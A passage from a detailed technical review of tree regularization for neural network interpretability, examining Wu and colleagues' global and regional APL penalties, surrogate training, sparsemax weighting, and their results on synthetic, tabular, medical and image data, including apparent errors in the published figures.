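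The examples cover few directions, which is a more serious limitation than having fewer examples than parameters, a shortage that many target networks share and that does not by itself make a network useless. Fifty weight vectors can differ along at most 49 independent directions in a space of 11,421 dimensions, and generating more examples by mixing those vectors adds no new directions. The recent pairs can show how the APL changes along the path that training has just taken, but they contain no information about the other 11,372 directions. Random weight vectors cover other directions, but they usually lie far from the current network, and Wu and colleagues later found such examples too noisy.

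Another drawback of mixing is that most of the artificial examples lie near the middle of the target network's recent path, while training needs the slope at the end of the path, where the network is now. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* sets the Dirichlet distribution so that all proportions are equally likely. Mixtures of J vectors therefore cluster around the average of those vectors, with a spread only 1/√(J + 1) times that of the originals, or 14% for 50 vectors.

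Another difficulty for the surrogate is that many different weight vectors describe the same network. If two hidden units in a layer swap places, together with all their connections, the network's predictions and APL stay the same. But the surrogate receives its inputs in a different order and may return a different estimate. The parabola network has 100! × 100! × 10! such orderings, more than 10³²², and nothing in the surrogate's design ensures that it gives the same estimate for all of them.

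This matters less within one training run than across restarts, because within a run the weights change gradually and each unit keeps its place. Two networks from different random starting points may compute similar functions with their units in unrelated positions, so a pair from one helps little in fitting the surrogate for the other. This may partly explain why restarts added noise and mixtures from a single run worked better.

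A possible remedy, which the group's papers do not test, is to give the surrogate the target network's predicted probabilities for the reference inputs instead of its weights. This could work because the APL is computed from a tree that depends only on the network's predictions. For the parabola task, the surrogate would take 350 numbers instead of 11,421, and reordering the hidden units would not change them. The gradient would still reach the weights, because the probabilities vary smoothly with them. For the sepsis data, which have 100,852 records, the input would no longer be smaller than the weights unless a small sample of records were enough.

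### Searching without a gradient

Some optimization methods need only a function's value, so they could use the true APL directly. Wu and colleagues tried estimating the gradient from small perturbations, and they also tried Nelder-Mead search, which keeps a set of candidate solutions and repeatedly replaces the worst one. They found that these methods either required an unreasonable amount of computation or tended to get stuck at solutions that depended on the starting point, which made the results hard to reproduce. They give no figures for this comparison.

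The parabola network has 11,421 weights, so perturbing them one at a time would require 11,421 new trees for a single training step. Most perturbations would not change any of the network's answers, giving an estimated slope of zero. Larger perturbations cross more of the APL's jumps but estimate the local slope less accurately. Nelder-Mead needs one more candidate than there are weights, so it would require 11,422 complete networks before the search begins.

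Another option is to replace CART with a differentiable tree-learning method, which needs no separate estimate. The comparison in the 2021 article does not include such a method.

### No guarantee, and the case for refitting

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that tree regularization lacks the theoretical guarantees of the L1 and L2 penalties, and they attribute this to the surrogate. An L2 penalty is an exact function of the weights, so we can analyze what minimizing it does. With tree regularization, training minimizes a learned estimate of the APL, and that estimate changes each time the surrogate is refit. A proof about the true APL would need a bound on the estimate's error, and no such bound exists.

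They reply that frequent refitting corrects the surrogate's mistakes. If the target network's weights suddenly move to a place where the surrogate is badly wrong, training may take some poor steps, but the next refit includes the new weights and many mixtures containing them, so the estimate recovers. They also point out that repeated runs gave similar results.

The first part of the reply is convincing for an isolated error but less so for one that persists. For example, if the estimated slope is wrong in a direction in which the recent weights have not varied, refitting on the same path adds no information about it. Refitting also cannot undo the poor steps already taken, so the target network may have moved toward a worse solution by the time the estimate improves.

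Wu and colleagues trained ten networks from random starting weights on the signal-and-noise task with a strong penalty. Seven ended with the same three-test tree, which checks features 0, 3 and 4, and two more had that tree with two extra tests. Wu and colleagues write that the remaining trees share the same splits and features, but the tree from the tenth run checks features 13, 1, 3 and 12. Features 12 and 13 belong to the half of the data that the researchers generated as pure noise. The tenth network answers yes for 99 of the 5,000 points, compared with 533 or 587 for the other nine. A strong penalty does make the outcome more consistent, since the trees varied widely in size and shape at a very weak penalty (λ = 0.01). But one run in ten still ended with a small tree for a different rule, even though the task has a known short rule.

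## How much accuracy is lost when one small tree must fit the whole network?

Comparing a network trained with tree regularization to the same network trained without a penalty shows how much accuracy is lost for simplicity. Comparing it to a network with an L1 or L2 penalty, or to an ordinary decision tree, at the same average path length (APL) shows whether it is more accurate than equally simple alternatives. Suppose an unpenalized network has an AUC of 0.90 and an APL of 40. At an APL of 8, it has an AUC of 0.80 with a tree penalty and 0.72 with an L2 penalty. The AUC with the tree penalty is then 0.08 higher than with L2, but 0.10 lower than with no penalty.

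Wu and colleagues mostly report the gain from tree regularization, not the accuracy lost. Their main evidence is a series of plots of test AUC against APL, where each point is a network trained at one value of λ. The curves for all penalties meet at the unpenalized network, where the paths are longest, so the loss is the drop in AUC from there to an APL that a reader can manage. They rarely quantify that drop in the text. The abstract's phrase "without sacrificing predictive power" comes in a comparison with L1 and L2 penalties.

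### Two synthetic tasks

In the parabola task, the true boundary is the curve x₂ = 5(x₁ − 0.5)² + 0.4, with 10% of the labels near it flipped. The researchers held back 150 of the 500 points for testing. They made the network much larger than the task required so that it would overfit without a penalty. At average path lengths between 0 and 5, the tree penalty gave a higher AUC than L1 or L2. Strong L1 and L2 penalties made the decision boundary nearly straight, while the tree penalty turned it into horizontal and vertical segments.

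A short calculation, which is not in the group's papers, shows why this shape helps. The positive region covers about 28% of the square. The best horizontal line misclassifies about 22% of the square. A tree with three tests can mark out a box (x₂ above 0.49, x₁ between 0.24 and 0.76) that misclassifies only 7%, with an APL of about 1.9. A parabola that opens upward is close to a box, so this task suits a penalty that favors boxes. A network that followed the curve exactly would misclassify only the points with flipped labels, so the box loses about seven percentage points of accuracy. The experiment cannot measure this loss properly because its unpenalized network was built to overfit.

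Wu and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 25 units on the signal-and-noise task. They report an AUC near 0.9 at an APL of 10 with the tree penalty, and say that L1 and L2 networks reach this AUC only with trees "nearly double in complexity", at APLs over 25. But 25 is two and a half times 10, and APLs above 14 are impossible on these data, so the comparison can at best rank the methods.

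Wu and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the three-test tree produced by the strong penalty recovers the process that generated the labels. A label is positive when feature 0 is on and a hidden process is in the first of its five states. The state isn't an input, so the network has to infer it from the other features. The tree predicts a positive label only when feature 3 is on, but in the first state feature 3 is on only half the time, so the tree misses half of the positive steps.

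The published probabilities for the hidden process allow a further check. In the long run, the process spends about 29% of its time in the first state and 18% in each of the others. The best prediction from the current step alone then has only three values:

| Features at the current step | Probability that the label is positive |
|---|---|
| Feature 0 on, feature 3 on, feature 4 off | 77% |
| Feature 0 on, features 3 to 6 all off | 32% |
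| Anything else | 0% |

These predictions have an AUC of about 0.94, and a cut-off of 0.5 turns them into exactly the three-test tree. A network can therefore rank cases well while its distilled tree misses half of the positives, because the tree is trained only to match the network's yes-or-no answers. A tree with probabilities in its leaves could reproduce all three values with five tests and an APL of about 2.6. The group's best plotted AUC for its hybrid model, described below, is about 0.955, so memory of earlier steps seems to add only about 0.02, and a network gains little on this task from being more complicated than a tree.

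### Sepsis, HIV and speech

The sepsis data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, and cover an average of 15 hours per patient. One recurrent network with 100 units predicts all five outcomes. The HIV data describe 53,236 patients in a European database, at intervals of four to six months. A network with 75 units uses 40 features to predict 15 outcomes, including whether the treatment suppresses the virus, whether the count of CD4 immune cells falls to a dangerous level, and whether the patient has trouble taking the drugs as prescribed. The speech data, called TIMIT, are recordings of 630 Americans reading ten sentences each, and another 75-unit network detects consonants that stop the flow of air, such as "b" and "g".

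In each case, Wu and colleagues compared the tree penalty with L1 and L2 penalties on the same network, and with CART trees fitted directly to the true labels with a range of leaf sizes. They also tried a mixture of L1 and L2, which followed the same trend as its two components. Wu and colleagues report these gains in the 2018 paper:

| Task | APL | Gain in AUC at equal APL |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
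| HIV, low CD4 count | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV, trouble taking the drugs | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Speech | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |

In 2021, Wu and colleagues described the gains differently, although the plots cover the same ranges. They reported a gain of 0.05 to 0.15 for both sepsis and speech at APLs of 20 to 30. That APL range cannot apply to every sepsis outcome, since the plot for mechanical ventilation ends at an APL of about 12.5.

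In 2021 the group put the limit for a simulable tree at an average path length (APL) of 10. Only the sepsis gains fall within that limit, while the gain for low CD4 counts starts at an APL of 10. For trouble taking the drugs, Wu and colleagues say that all the methods are quite poor at shorter path lengths, which they attribute to the difficulty of the problem. On these tasks, the tree penalty does better than the other methods mostly among networks whose trees are too long to follow.

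The loss of accuracy is clearest on the speech task, where the average path length (APL) falls from 60 to 30 before the network loses too much accuracy. A readable tree would therefore require a larger loss than the researchers were willing to accept. The article does not define "too much", so how much larger is unclear. The gain of 0.05 to 0.10 on this task occurs at an APL of 30 or below, where the penalized network has already lost some accuracy.

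The accuracy lost to tree regularization is hard to judge on some medical outcomes because the networks predict them poorly. The labels on the AUC axis stop at 0.70 for low CD4 counts and for death in hospital. A network this weak has less accuracy to lose, so a small loss on such a task is little evidence of how much the penalty would reduce a strong network's accuracy.

Wu and colleagues did not expect the loss of accuracy to be small in every case. In a 2019 preprint of the later article, they wrote that they had "been fortunate" so far, but that there was "little guarantee" that a tree both readable and faithful to its network would exist. Engineers who predict whether a power grid will stay stable faced the same trade-off between accuracy and agreement with a tree, and adopted the tree penalty to ease it. *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert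 Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024) describes an "unacceptable sacrifice" of accuracy when the network and tree are pushed to agree closely.

### A hybrid with a Markov model

Wu and colleagues also combined the recurrent network with a hidden Markov model, which they consider interpretable. The hidden Markov model assumes a patient is in one of a fixed number of unobserved states at any time. It has a probability for each starting state, for each move between states, and for the measurements each state produces. Every hour, it updates the probability of each state using the previous hour's probabilities and the new measurements. A logistic regression then makes a prediction by converting a weighted sum of the state probabilities into a single probability.

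The recurrent network is trained to correct the Markov model's remaining errors. The two models train together but keep separate parameters, and the tree penalty applies only to the recurrent network's output. When the average path length (APL) is 0, the Markov model makes the predictions alone. Accuracy therefore doesn't fall below the Markov model's, whereas the accuracy of a recurrent network on its own falls to chance as its APL approaches 0.

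The lowest and highest labels on the axes of the published plots give a rough idea of how far the results spread:

| Task | AUC, recurrent network | APL, recurrent network | AUC, hybrid | APL, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and noise | 0.5–1.0 | 0–40 | 0.935–0.955 | 0–30 |
| Sepsis, death in hospital | 0.5–0.7 | 0–30 | 0.72–0.75 | 0–30 |
| Sepsis, ventilation | 0.5–0.9 | 0–12.5 | 0.82–0.90 | 0–10 |
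| Speech | 0.5–1.0 | 20–60 | 0.86–0.96 | 0–80 |

Even the strongest penalty cannot lower the hybrid's accuracy by much more than the width of these ranges, which is about 0.03 for death in hospital, 0.08 for ventilation and 0.10 for speech. The loss is small because the Markov model accounts for most of the hybrid's accuracy. For death in hospital, the hybrid's lowest accuracy is about the same as the recurrent network's highest. This suggests that a Markov model with 50 states predicts these deaths about as well as the recurrent network does without any penalty. If so, the recurrent network was a weak baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost by making a model simpler.

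The best-known figures for the hybrid do not match the plots. Wu and colleagues write that it needs an APL of 28 to reach an AUC of 0.88 on ventilation, while a recurrent network with the same number of states needs 60. But the ventilation plots end at about 10 for the hybrid and 12.5 for the recurrent network. The sepsis table in the appendix explains the difference, because it adds up the APLs of the trees for all five outcomes. Dividing by five gives averages of 5.6 and 12 per outcome, both within the plotted ranges.

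The hybrid's advantage is still about a factor of two, but the figures combine the AUC for one outcome with the path lengths for five. The recurrent network alone reaches an AUC of 0.88 on ventilation only with trees whose average APL is 12, which is already above the group's limit of 10.

The hybrid's APL of 5.6 tests also leaves out the work of following the Markov model, because it measures only the network's part of the prediction. With 50 states, each update uses 50 × 50 = 2,500 transition probabilities and then compares the patient's 35 measurements with what each state would produce. A doctor might find the states meaningful, for instance if one corresponds to failing kidneys, but no one could do the update by hand in reasonable time. The hybrid as a whole is therefore not simulable in Lipton's sense, even at an APL of 0.

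### Images and the need for meaningful features

The image experiments in the 2021 article show the loss of accuracy more directly. Wu and colleagues used MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), which have ten classes each. The target network is small, with three layers and 128 units in each hidden layer, and takes every pixel of a 32 × 32 image as input. The distilled tree tests the average brightness of boxes from grids of 2 × 2, 4 × 4, 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and so on. The first four grids provide 340 features.

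Without a penalty, the network was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than a plain decision tree on both data sets. A weak tree penalty left its accuracy about the same, while a strong one lowered it to about that of the plain tree, a loss of more than 10 points. Between these extremes, at low to moderate average path lengths (APLs), the tree penalty gave better accuracy than L1, L2 or a plain tree, especially on FashionMNIST. L1 and L2 had little effect until they were strong enough to reduce the network to guessing.

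Even a short tree is of no use to a reader if it tests single pixels, but a test of whether the lower left quarter of the image is nearly blank can at least be related to the shape of a digit. To see which parts of an image their trees used, the researchers took ten random images from each data set and outlined the boxes the trees tested. With stronger penalties, there were fewer boxes. Many lay on curves or edges, and others lay on blank areas, which can also distinguish digits, such as a 7 from a 9.

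Wu and colleagues judged these outlines by eye and found them sensible. But the APL counts a test on a quarter of the image the same as a test on a four-pixel patch, even though such a small patch is hardly more meaningful than a single pixel. So a strong penalty reduces the number of tests without favoring the large boxes a person could interpret.

Averaging also discards information that the network can use. A vertical stroke and a horizontal stroke of the same size give a box the same average brightness. The network can tell them apart from the pixels, but the tree must test several smaller boxes, which lengthens its paths. The penalty then discourages the network from using the direction of the stroke, although a person would find that distinction simple. If the tree had a feature for stroke direction, the same network would have a lower APL and therefore a smaller penalty. The choice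 of features therefore affects both how readable the tree is and how much accuracy is lost to the penalty.

The group acknowledges that someone has to design such features for each kind of data, and that simple boxes will probably not be enough for richer collections such as ImageNet's photographs of everyday objects. It suggests using several filters per box, or outlines that follow the objects in the picture.

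Speech has the same difficulty. The 26 features in the TIMIT task are coefficients that summarize the spectrum of the sound, along with their rates of change. Even if the penalty had brought the APL down to 5, the tree would still have tested these coefficients against thresholds. Wu and colleagues accept that speech needs other features. Most features in the medical tasks, however, are quantities familiar to doctors, such as age, blood pressure or platelet count. Medicine is therefore a favorable case for the method, and the results there may not carry over to data without such features.

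### Later tests with a single tree

In 2021, Wu and colleagues compared the global penalty with the regional one, and the results for the global penalty were less favorable than in 2018. On the four public tabular data sets, few globally penalized networks had both a low APL and a good F1 score.

The unpenalized network also did poorly on these data, because it overfitted. The researchers trained it for 500 epochs without stopping early, to "preserve overfitting effects". People usually stop training when accuracy on held-back data begins to fall. An unpenalized network trained that way would probably have scored higher, and the measured loss of accuracy from every penalty would then have been larger.

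The bank marketing task is to predict which customers will subscribe to a product, and about 12% of them do. A rule that predicts yes for everyone has an F1 score of about 0.21, since it finds every subscriber but is right only 12% of the time. The labels on the plot's F1 axis stop at 0.20, so none of the methods, with or without a penalty, can have done much better than this rule. Their ranking on this task therefore means little.

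The researchers also returned to sepsis, with four treatments as outcomes: drugs that raise blood pressure, sedation, ventilation and kidney replacement therapy. They measured the APL within groups of patients, defined by severity of illness in one set of plots and by hospital unit in the other. In three of the eight plots, networks with the global penalty stayed very close to the unpenalized ones. In two others, some of these networks had both low accuracy and long paths.

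These results are hard to reconcile with the 2018 gains of 0.05 to 0.10 at APLs of 2 to 10. They do not directly contradict those gains, because the outcomes and the way of measuring APL had changed. But they show that the global penalty can fail on the data where it had seemed to work best, even when the same researchers apply it.

In the later HIV plots, no method, including the unpenalized network, predicted the onset of AIDS well. The AUC axis for that outcome runs only from 0.55 to 0.59.

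### Runs, baselines and test data

The 2018 plots show one point per trained network and no error bars, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference between neighboring points comes from λ and how much from random variation between training runs. The 2021 comparisons on tabular and sepsis data help with this by using three runs at each of 20 regularization strengths. However, they also show the runs as individual points with no estimate of uncertainty, and three runs are few for a method whose early versions often gave different results when repeated.

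Comparing the penalties' best networks at a given APL adds a bias. With 20 strengths and three runs, each penalty has 60 networks per data set, and the plots show their scores on the test data. If one penalty has ten networks near that APL and another has two, the first is more likely to have one that scores well by chance. L2 produced few networks with low APLs, so this bias favors the tree penalties. It would be fairer to choose each penalty's network at that APL on validation data and report only that network's test score.

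The tuning of the baselines also matters, particularly for the image experiments. Wu and colleagues tried the same ten strengths for every penalty, from 0 to 1.0, with each nonzero value two or five times the one before. But a strength of 0.001 has a different effect when it multiplies a sum of 149,000 absolute weights than when it multiplies an estimated path length of 10. For the parabola task, the group shows six L1 boundaries with strengths from 0.0005 to 0.0045, four of which use strengths between 0.0025 and 0.0045. The image experiments have no value between 0.001 and 0.005. A useful range of L1 strengths may therefore lie between the values tested, and the coarse steps could partly explain what looks like a sudden collapse.

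The published numbers also contain errors. In the appendix to the 2018 paper, five of the hybrid's values for low CD4 counts in HIV are identical to its values for ventilation in sepsis. Two unrelated tasks are very unlikely to produce the same five numbers, so someone probably copied them by mistake, and they should not count as evidence about HIV.

Both the 2018 and the 2021 papers report 11,786 patients in the sepsis data, with 7,070 for training, 1,769 for validation and 294 for testing, but these three groups add up to only 9,133. The printed 294 is probably 2,947 without its last digit, because 2,947 patients remain after training and validation, and a test set of that size would make the split almost exactly 60%, 15% and 25%.

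The size of the test set affects how far the sepsis gains can be trusted. Suppose a quarter of the test patients died and a network has an AUC of 0.70. Treating each patient as one case, a standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.04 with 294 patients and 0.01 with 2,947. A gain of 0.05 could easily be due to chance with 294 patients but is very unlikely to be with 2,947. Because every method is tested on the same patients, the error in the difference between two methods is usually somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. If the test set did have 2,947 patients, as the arithmetic implies, the unknown variation between training runs is a bigger weakness of the sepsis results than the size of the test set.

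## What changes when each region of the input has its own tree?

Regional tree regularization fits a separate decision tree to the network's predictions in each region of the input space and penalizes the largest average path length (APL) among these trees. All regions still share the weights of a single target network. Wu and colleagues proposed this version because training a network to resemble a single tree "could lead to neither interpretable nor performant optima".

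### Why a single tree can fail

A single tree has to hold the rules for every kind of case. If surgical and cardiac patients need different rules, the tree needs tests that separate the two groups, followed by the rules for each. With many such groups, the tree becomes too large to read.

The global penalty also averages over all inputs, so small groups have little influence on it. In the later sepsis experiments, the least severely ill patients account for 8,676 hourly records, about 9% of the 100,852 used for the earlier sepsis trees. If a tree needed five more tests per record to approximate the network for these patients, the global APL would rise by only about 0.43.

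Training can also oversimplify the predictions for a group. To treat a small group differently, the tree has to test whether a patient belongs to it, and that test lengthens other patients' paths too. If the network gives everyone in the group the same answer, many of these tests disappear, but the network makes errors on a few patients. Wu and colleagues warn that the global penalty can make a network ignore an entire severity group, which would make it useless for those patients.

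### Regions and local explanations

A region is a part of the input space that researchers define before training, such as all patients in one hospital unit. Regions do not overlap. Wu and colleagues argue that regions suit the way people think, since doctors in intensive care do not expect the same treatment rules to apply to every category of patient.

A regional tree describes the network's behavior across its whole region, except where the two disagree. Local explanations cover much less. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, fits a simple linear model to a network's behavior near one input. The linear model doesn't show how far from that input it still holds, so a doctor cannot tell whether it applies to a similar patient.

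Wu and colleagues compared the approaches on toy data with two features, where the true boundary changes abruptly at x = 0.4. With a single tree, the network learned a boundary that missed this change. When they made the regions as small as possible to imitate local explanations, neighboring points followed very different rules. With two regions that met at 0.4, the network learned a simple boundary in each.

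### The largest APL instead of the sum

Let Ωᵣ(W) be the APL of the tree fitted to the network's predictions on the inputs in region r. With R regions, the penalty is

Ω_regional(W) = max(Ω₁(W), Ω₂(W), …, Ω_R(W))

As with the global penalty, training uses estimates of these APLs, here from one surrogate network per region.

Wu and colleagues call this an L0 norm, but the largest entry in a list of non-negative numbers is usually called the L∞ norm. L0 normally means the number of nonzero entries, which here would be the number of regions whose tree has at least one test. Minimizing that number would reward the constant answers that the penalty is meant to prevent. The label probably refers to sparsity, because only a few regions contribute to the penalty at any time. In the article's plots, "L0 regional tree" is the version that uses the maximum and "L1 regional tree" is the version that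 adds up the APLs.

Penalizing the sum of the regions' APLs, the more obvious choice, can lead the network to give the same answer throughout a region. Suppose region A has 40 examples, 10 of them positive, and a tree with one test, while region B has 960 examples and an APL of 6. If the network answers no throughout A, it makes 10 more errors and the sum falls by 1. If shortening B's paths by one test would cause 30 more errors, training simplifies A first. Penalizing the maximum APL doesn't encourage this, because the maximum stays at 6 when A's tree loses its test.

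Wu and colleagues also saw this collapse when they trained networks on toy data with one simple region and one more complex region. With the sum, training from two different starting points led to a constant answer in one of the regions each time, while with the maximum, both regions kept a boundary.

Wu and colleagues describe the sum as equivalent to penalizing a single tree that first branches by region. This is true only if the regions contain the same number of inputs, because the APL of a single tree weights each region by its number of inputs. When A collapses, the sum falls by 1, but the APL of the single tree falls by only 0.04. The sum therefore rewards the collapse of small regions much more strongly than the global penalty.

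The maximum, however, does not penalize regions below the largest APL. If the hardest region cannot get below nine tests without a large loss of accuracy, an easy region can stay at seven even if two would be enough.

### Why training uses sparsemax

With a plain maximum, each training step penalizes only the most complex region. But the regions share their weights, so a step that shortens one tree can lengthen another, which then becomes the maximum. Wu and colleagues found that training was slow and often alternated between lowering one region's APL and raising another's.

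A common way to smooth a maximum is softmax, which gives each region a weight proportional to the exponential of its APL. Every region then has some weight, including the simplest. Wu and colleagues instead use sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced as an alternative that can return weights of exactly zero. It finds the non-negative weights that add up to 1 and lie closest to the original list of values, by the following steps:

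1. Sort the values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k × (the kth value) is greater than the sum of the first k values.
3. Subtract 1 from that sum and divide by k to get a threshold, τ.
4. Subtract τ from every value and replace negative results with 0.

Suppose three regions have APLs of 6, 5.6 and 2. For k = 2, the left side is 1 + 2 × 5.6 = 12.2, which is greater than 6 + 5.6 = 11.6. For k = 3, the left side is 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, which is less than 13.6, so k = 2. The threshold is (11.6 − 1)/2 = 5.3, and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The weighted sum of the APLs is 5.88, slightly below the true maximum of 6. Training now simplifies the two most complex regions together, which reduces the alternation, and leaves the third alone.

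| Regional APLs | Sparsemax weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5.6, 2 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.59, 0.40, 0.01 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

In the first row, softmax puts so little weight on the simplest region that the difference from sparsemax hardly matters. The difference matters more in the second row, where the trees are already short. The region with an APL of 1 still has 9% of the weight under softmax, and shortening its tree further pushes the region toward a constant answer. Under sparsemax, any region whose APL is at least one test below the largest has zero weight. In the experiments, the sum, the L2 norm and softmax reduced simple regions to trivial answers, and only sparsemax avoided this.

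Because the weights depend on the APLs, shortening one region's tree can raise the weighted sum. If two regions have APLs of 6 and 5.4, the weighted sum is 5.88. If the second APL falls to 5.2, the sum rises to 5.92, because more weight moves to the larger value. Gradient descent on this sum would then lengthen the second tree. Treating the weights as constants when computing the gradient avoids the problem.

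### Results on synthetic and tabular data

The 2019 preprint of the later article has the clearest demonstration. Wu and colleagues placed five rectangles side by side, each 1 unit wide and 0.5 units tall, with the last two positioned slightly higher than the first three. They treated the horizontal span of each rectangle as a region. The training set had only 250 points, with 5% of the labels flipped, while the test set was dense and had no flipped labels.

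| Penalty | Test accuracy | Mean APL over the five regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| Global tree | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Regional trees, sum | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Regional trees, sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The sparsemax version was 8.5 percentage points more accurate than the global penalty, with paths about two tests longer. But a small global tree can solve this task. If the points inside the rectangles are positive, a tree can test the horizontal position once and then check the lower and upper edges, using five tests in total and at most three on any path. The global penalty failed because training did not find this solution, and Wu and colleagues concede in a footnote that very careful tuning might have found it. The regional penalty also used extra information, since one of its region boundaries lies exactly where the rectangles shift.

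The next experiments used the same four public tabular data sets as the node-count comparison. Wu and colleagues formed five regions with k-means, which groups similar examples around a chosen number of centers. They measured each network's APL as the mean over the five regions. This measure somewhat favors the regional penalties, because the global penalty was not designed to reduce it.

The table below lists the APLs at which they report higher F1 scores for the regional penalty than for the global one. The last column gives the F1 score, calculated from the public data, of a rule that predicts yes for every input.

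| Data set | Examples | APL range where the regional penalty leads | Highest F1 label on the plot | F1 of always answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 3–6 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Gamma rays | 19,020 | 4–7 | 0.75 | 0.79 or 0.52 |
| Adult income | 48,842 | 5–8 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Wine quality | 4,898 | 3–4 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

All four ranges are within the group's limit of 10 for a readable tree. However, the income data are the only clear case of a regional penalty improving a network that had learned something useful. For gamma rays, the constant rule has an F1 score of 0.79 if the gamma signal is the positive class and 0.52 if the background is. For wine, Wu and colleagues count wines that score at least 5 as positive, which is about 96% of them. An F1 score of 0.80 would then be far worse than the constant rule's, so the article probably misdescribes the labels or the scores.

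Wu and colleagues report no lead at APLs below these ranges. At high regularization strengths, where the paths are very short, the network's scores converged with those of regional decision trees, which are CART trees fitted to the true labels in each region without using a network.

### Results for sepsis and HIV

For sepsis, intensive care doctors suggested two ways to define the regions. One uses the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, to split patients into three groups: more than one standard deviation below the mean, within one standard deviation of it, and more than one above it. The other uses the five hospital units: medical, surgical, trauma surgical, cardiac and cardiac surgical. Each definition has four plots of AUC against APL, one per treatment.

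Wu and colleagues report that every plot has a range of APLs where the regional penalty did much better than all the other methods. They don't give the limits of these ranges, so the gain is hard to quantify. The APL axes of all eight plots end at 12 or 14, and the best networks often lie at the readable end. The gain in every plot is the strongest evidence for the regional penalty, because it holds for two unrelated definitions of the regions on data where the global penalty often failed.

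The published trees for mechanical ventilation use different measurements in different regions. For the most severely ill patients, one test reproduces all of the network's answers. The network predicts ventilation if the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, is at most about 12.9. For the least ill patients, the tree has three tests, which check the concentration of oxygen the patient breathes in and the oxygen level in the blood.

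Placing a test of the SOFA score above these two trees would join them into a single tree with five tests and no path longer than four. They therefore don't support the claim by Wu and colleagues in the 2019 preprint that a single tree covering both groups would either lose detail or be very large. In the published version, they wrote only that a single tree risks losing "granularity or simplicity". The middle group may be harder to describe, and the article includes no tree for it. If the total is again 100,852 records, about 80% of them belong to this group.

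The HIV results are weaker. On the advice of medical experts, Wu and colleagues divided patients by their initial CD4 cell count: below 200 cells per cubic millimeter, 200–300, 300–500 and above 500. They report that the regional penalty performed best on all four outcomes they plotted. For the onset of AIDS, which no method predicted well, APLs were between about 4 and 6. On the other three plots, the lowest APL labels are 10 for death, 12.5 for suppression of the virus and 14 for trouble taking the drugs, so at face value almost none of these networks has a readable tree.

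The published HIV trees do not fit these axes. The tree for the group with the highest mortality has an APL of about 3.1, but the plot for death starts at 10. The plotted values may be sums over several trees, but the article does not explain the difference. The record counts are also suspicious. Two trees for different patient groups both contain exactly 71,289 records, and all three trees have a leaf with exactly 3,574 negative cases. Such matches are very unlikely in separate groups, so someone probably reused numbers from one diagram in another. Wu and colleagues cite the differences between these trees as a sign that the network follows different rules in each group, but the doubtful counts make the trees poor evidence for this.

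### Who chooses the regions

Doctors chose the regions for the medical tasks, and an algorithm chose them for the tabular data. Wu and colleagues see this choice as a chance to build expert knowledge into the network. They did not test deliberately poor regions, so readers must infer the effect of a bad choice from the definition of the penalty.

A region that mixes very different kinds of cases needs a deep tree. Its APL is then the largest, so sparsemax applies the whole penalty to that region. This may reduce accuracy there without producing a readable tree.

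The penalty also has no effect on regions that are too small. CART cannot split a group with fewer than 2h examples, where h is the minimum leaf size, so the APL of such a region is always 0, however complicated the network's behavior is there. With h = 1,000, a hospital unit with 1,900 records would have no penalty.

Severity groups raise another difficulty, because the SOFA score gives points for vasopressors and breathing support, both of which the network has to predict. Patients can therefore be in the high-severity region partly because they are already receiving the treatment, which makes a short tree easier to find. Hospital unit is a cleaner way to divide patients, although it also reflects earlier decisions about their care.

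The boundary between regions can also mislead a reader. Two patients whose severity scores differ by one point may fall under different trees, even if the network treats them almost identically. Their explanations then differ only because of where the researchers set the cut-off.

An experiment with random regions would help show how much the choice of regions matters. If random regions worked as well as hospital units, the gains would come from having more trees, and expert knowledge would add little. The k-means results give some reason to suspect this, since no expert was involved, but apart from those on the income data, they are too weak to rely on.

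### Are several small trees easier to read?

To follow one prediction, a reader needs only one path in one tree, but must first find the input's region. This is easy when the regions are hospital units, because every patient's unit is on record. With k-means, the reader must compare the input with five centers on every feature. For the wine data, which have 11 features, this takes 55 subtractions and 55 squarings before the tree's first test. The APL doesn't include this work. Lipton's definition of simulability covers every calculation behind a prediction, so the k-means versions are hard to call simulable even at an APL of 3.

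Checking the whole network requires reading all the trees. Five trees with seven tests each have 35 tests in total. A single tree that used four tests to identify the region and then continued with the same five trees would have 39. The two forms contain almost the same information, and the main benefit of separate trees is that each has a familiar heading, such as "cardiac surgery".

The number of trees also grows when a network predicts several outcomes, because each outcome needs its own tree in each region. The sepsis network has five outcomes, so it needs 15 trees with three severity groups and 25 with five hospital units. The HIV network has 15 outcomes and four regions, so it needs 60 trees, compared with 15 under the global penalty. Wu and colleagues showed a set of nine sepsis trees to one intensive care doctor, who found the division into regions helpful, but they did not compare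 how well people read regional trees with how well they read a single larger tree.

### Methods that learn the regions

Later researchers have developed models that find the regions during training. In Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning*, the user sets the number of regions and the maximum depth of the trees. A linear function, called the gate, assigns each input a probability of belonging to each region. Training starts from a random gate and repeats three steps:

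1. Fit one shallow tree per region, weighting each example by its probability of belonging there.
2. Multiply each example's gate probabilities by the probability that each tree gives to the correct label, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the gate toward these new values with a linear regression.

In one example, the gate gives three trees probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a training input, and the trees give its correct label probabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. The products are 0.70, 0.18 and 0.05, which rescale to about 0.75, 0.19 and 0.05. The input's weights therefore shift toward the tree that already predicts it best. After training, each prediction uses only the most probable tree, because a weighted mixture of several would be harder to follow.

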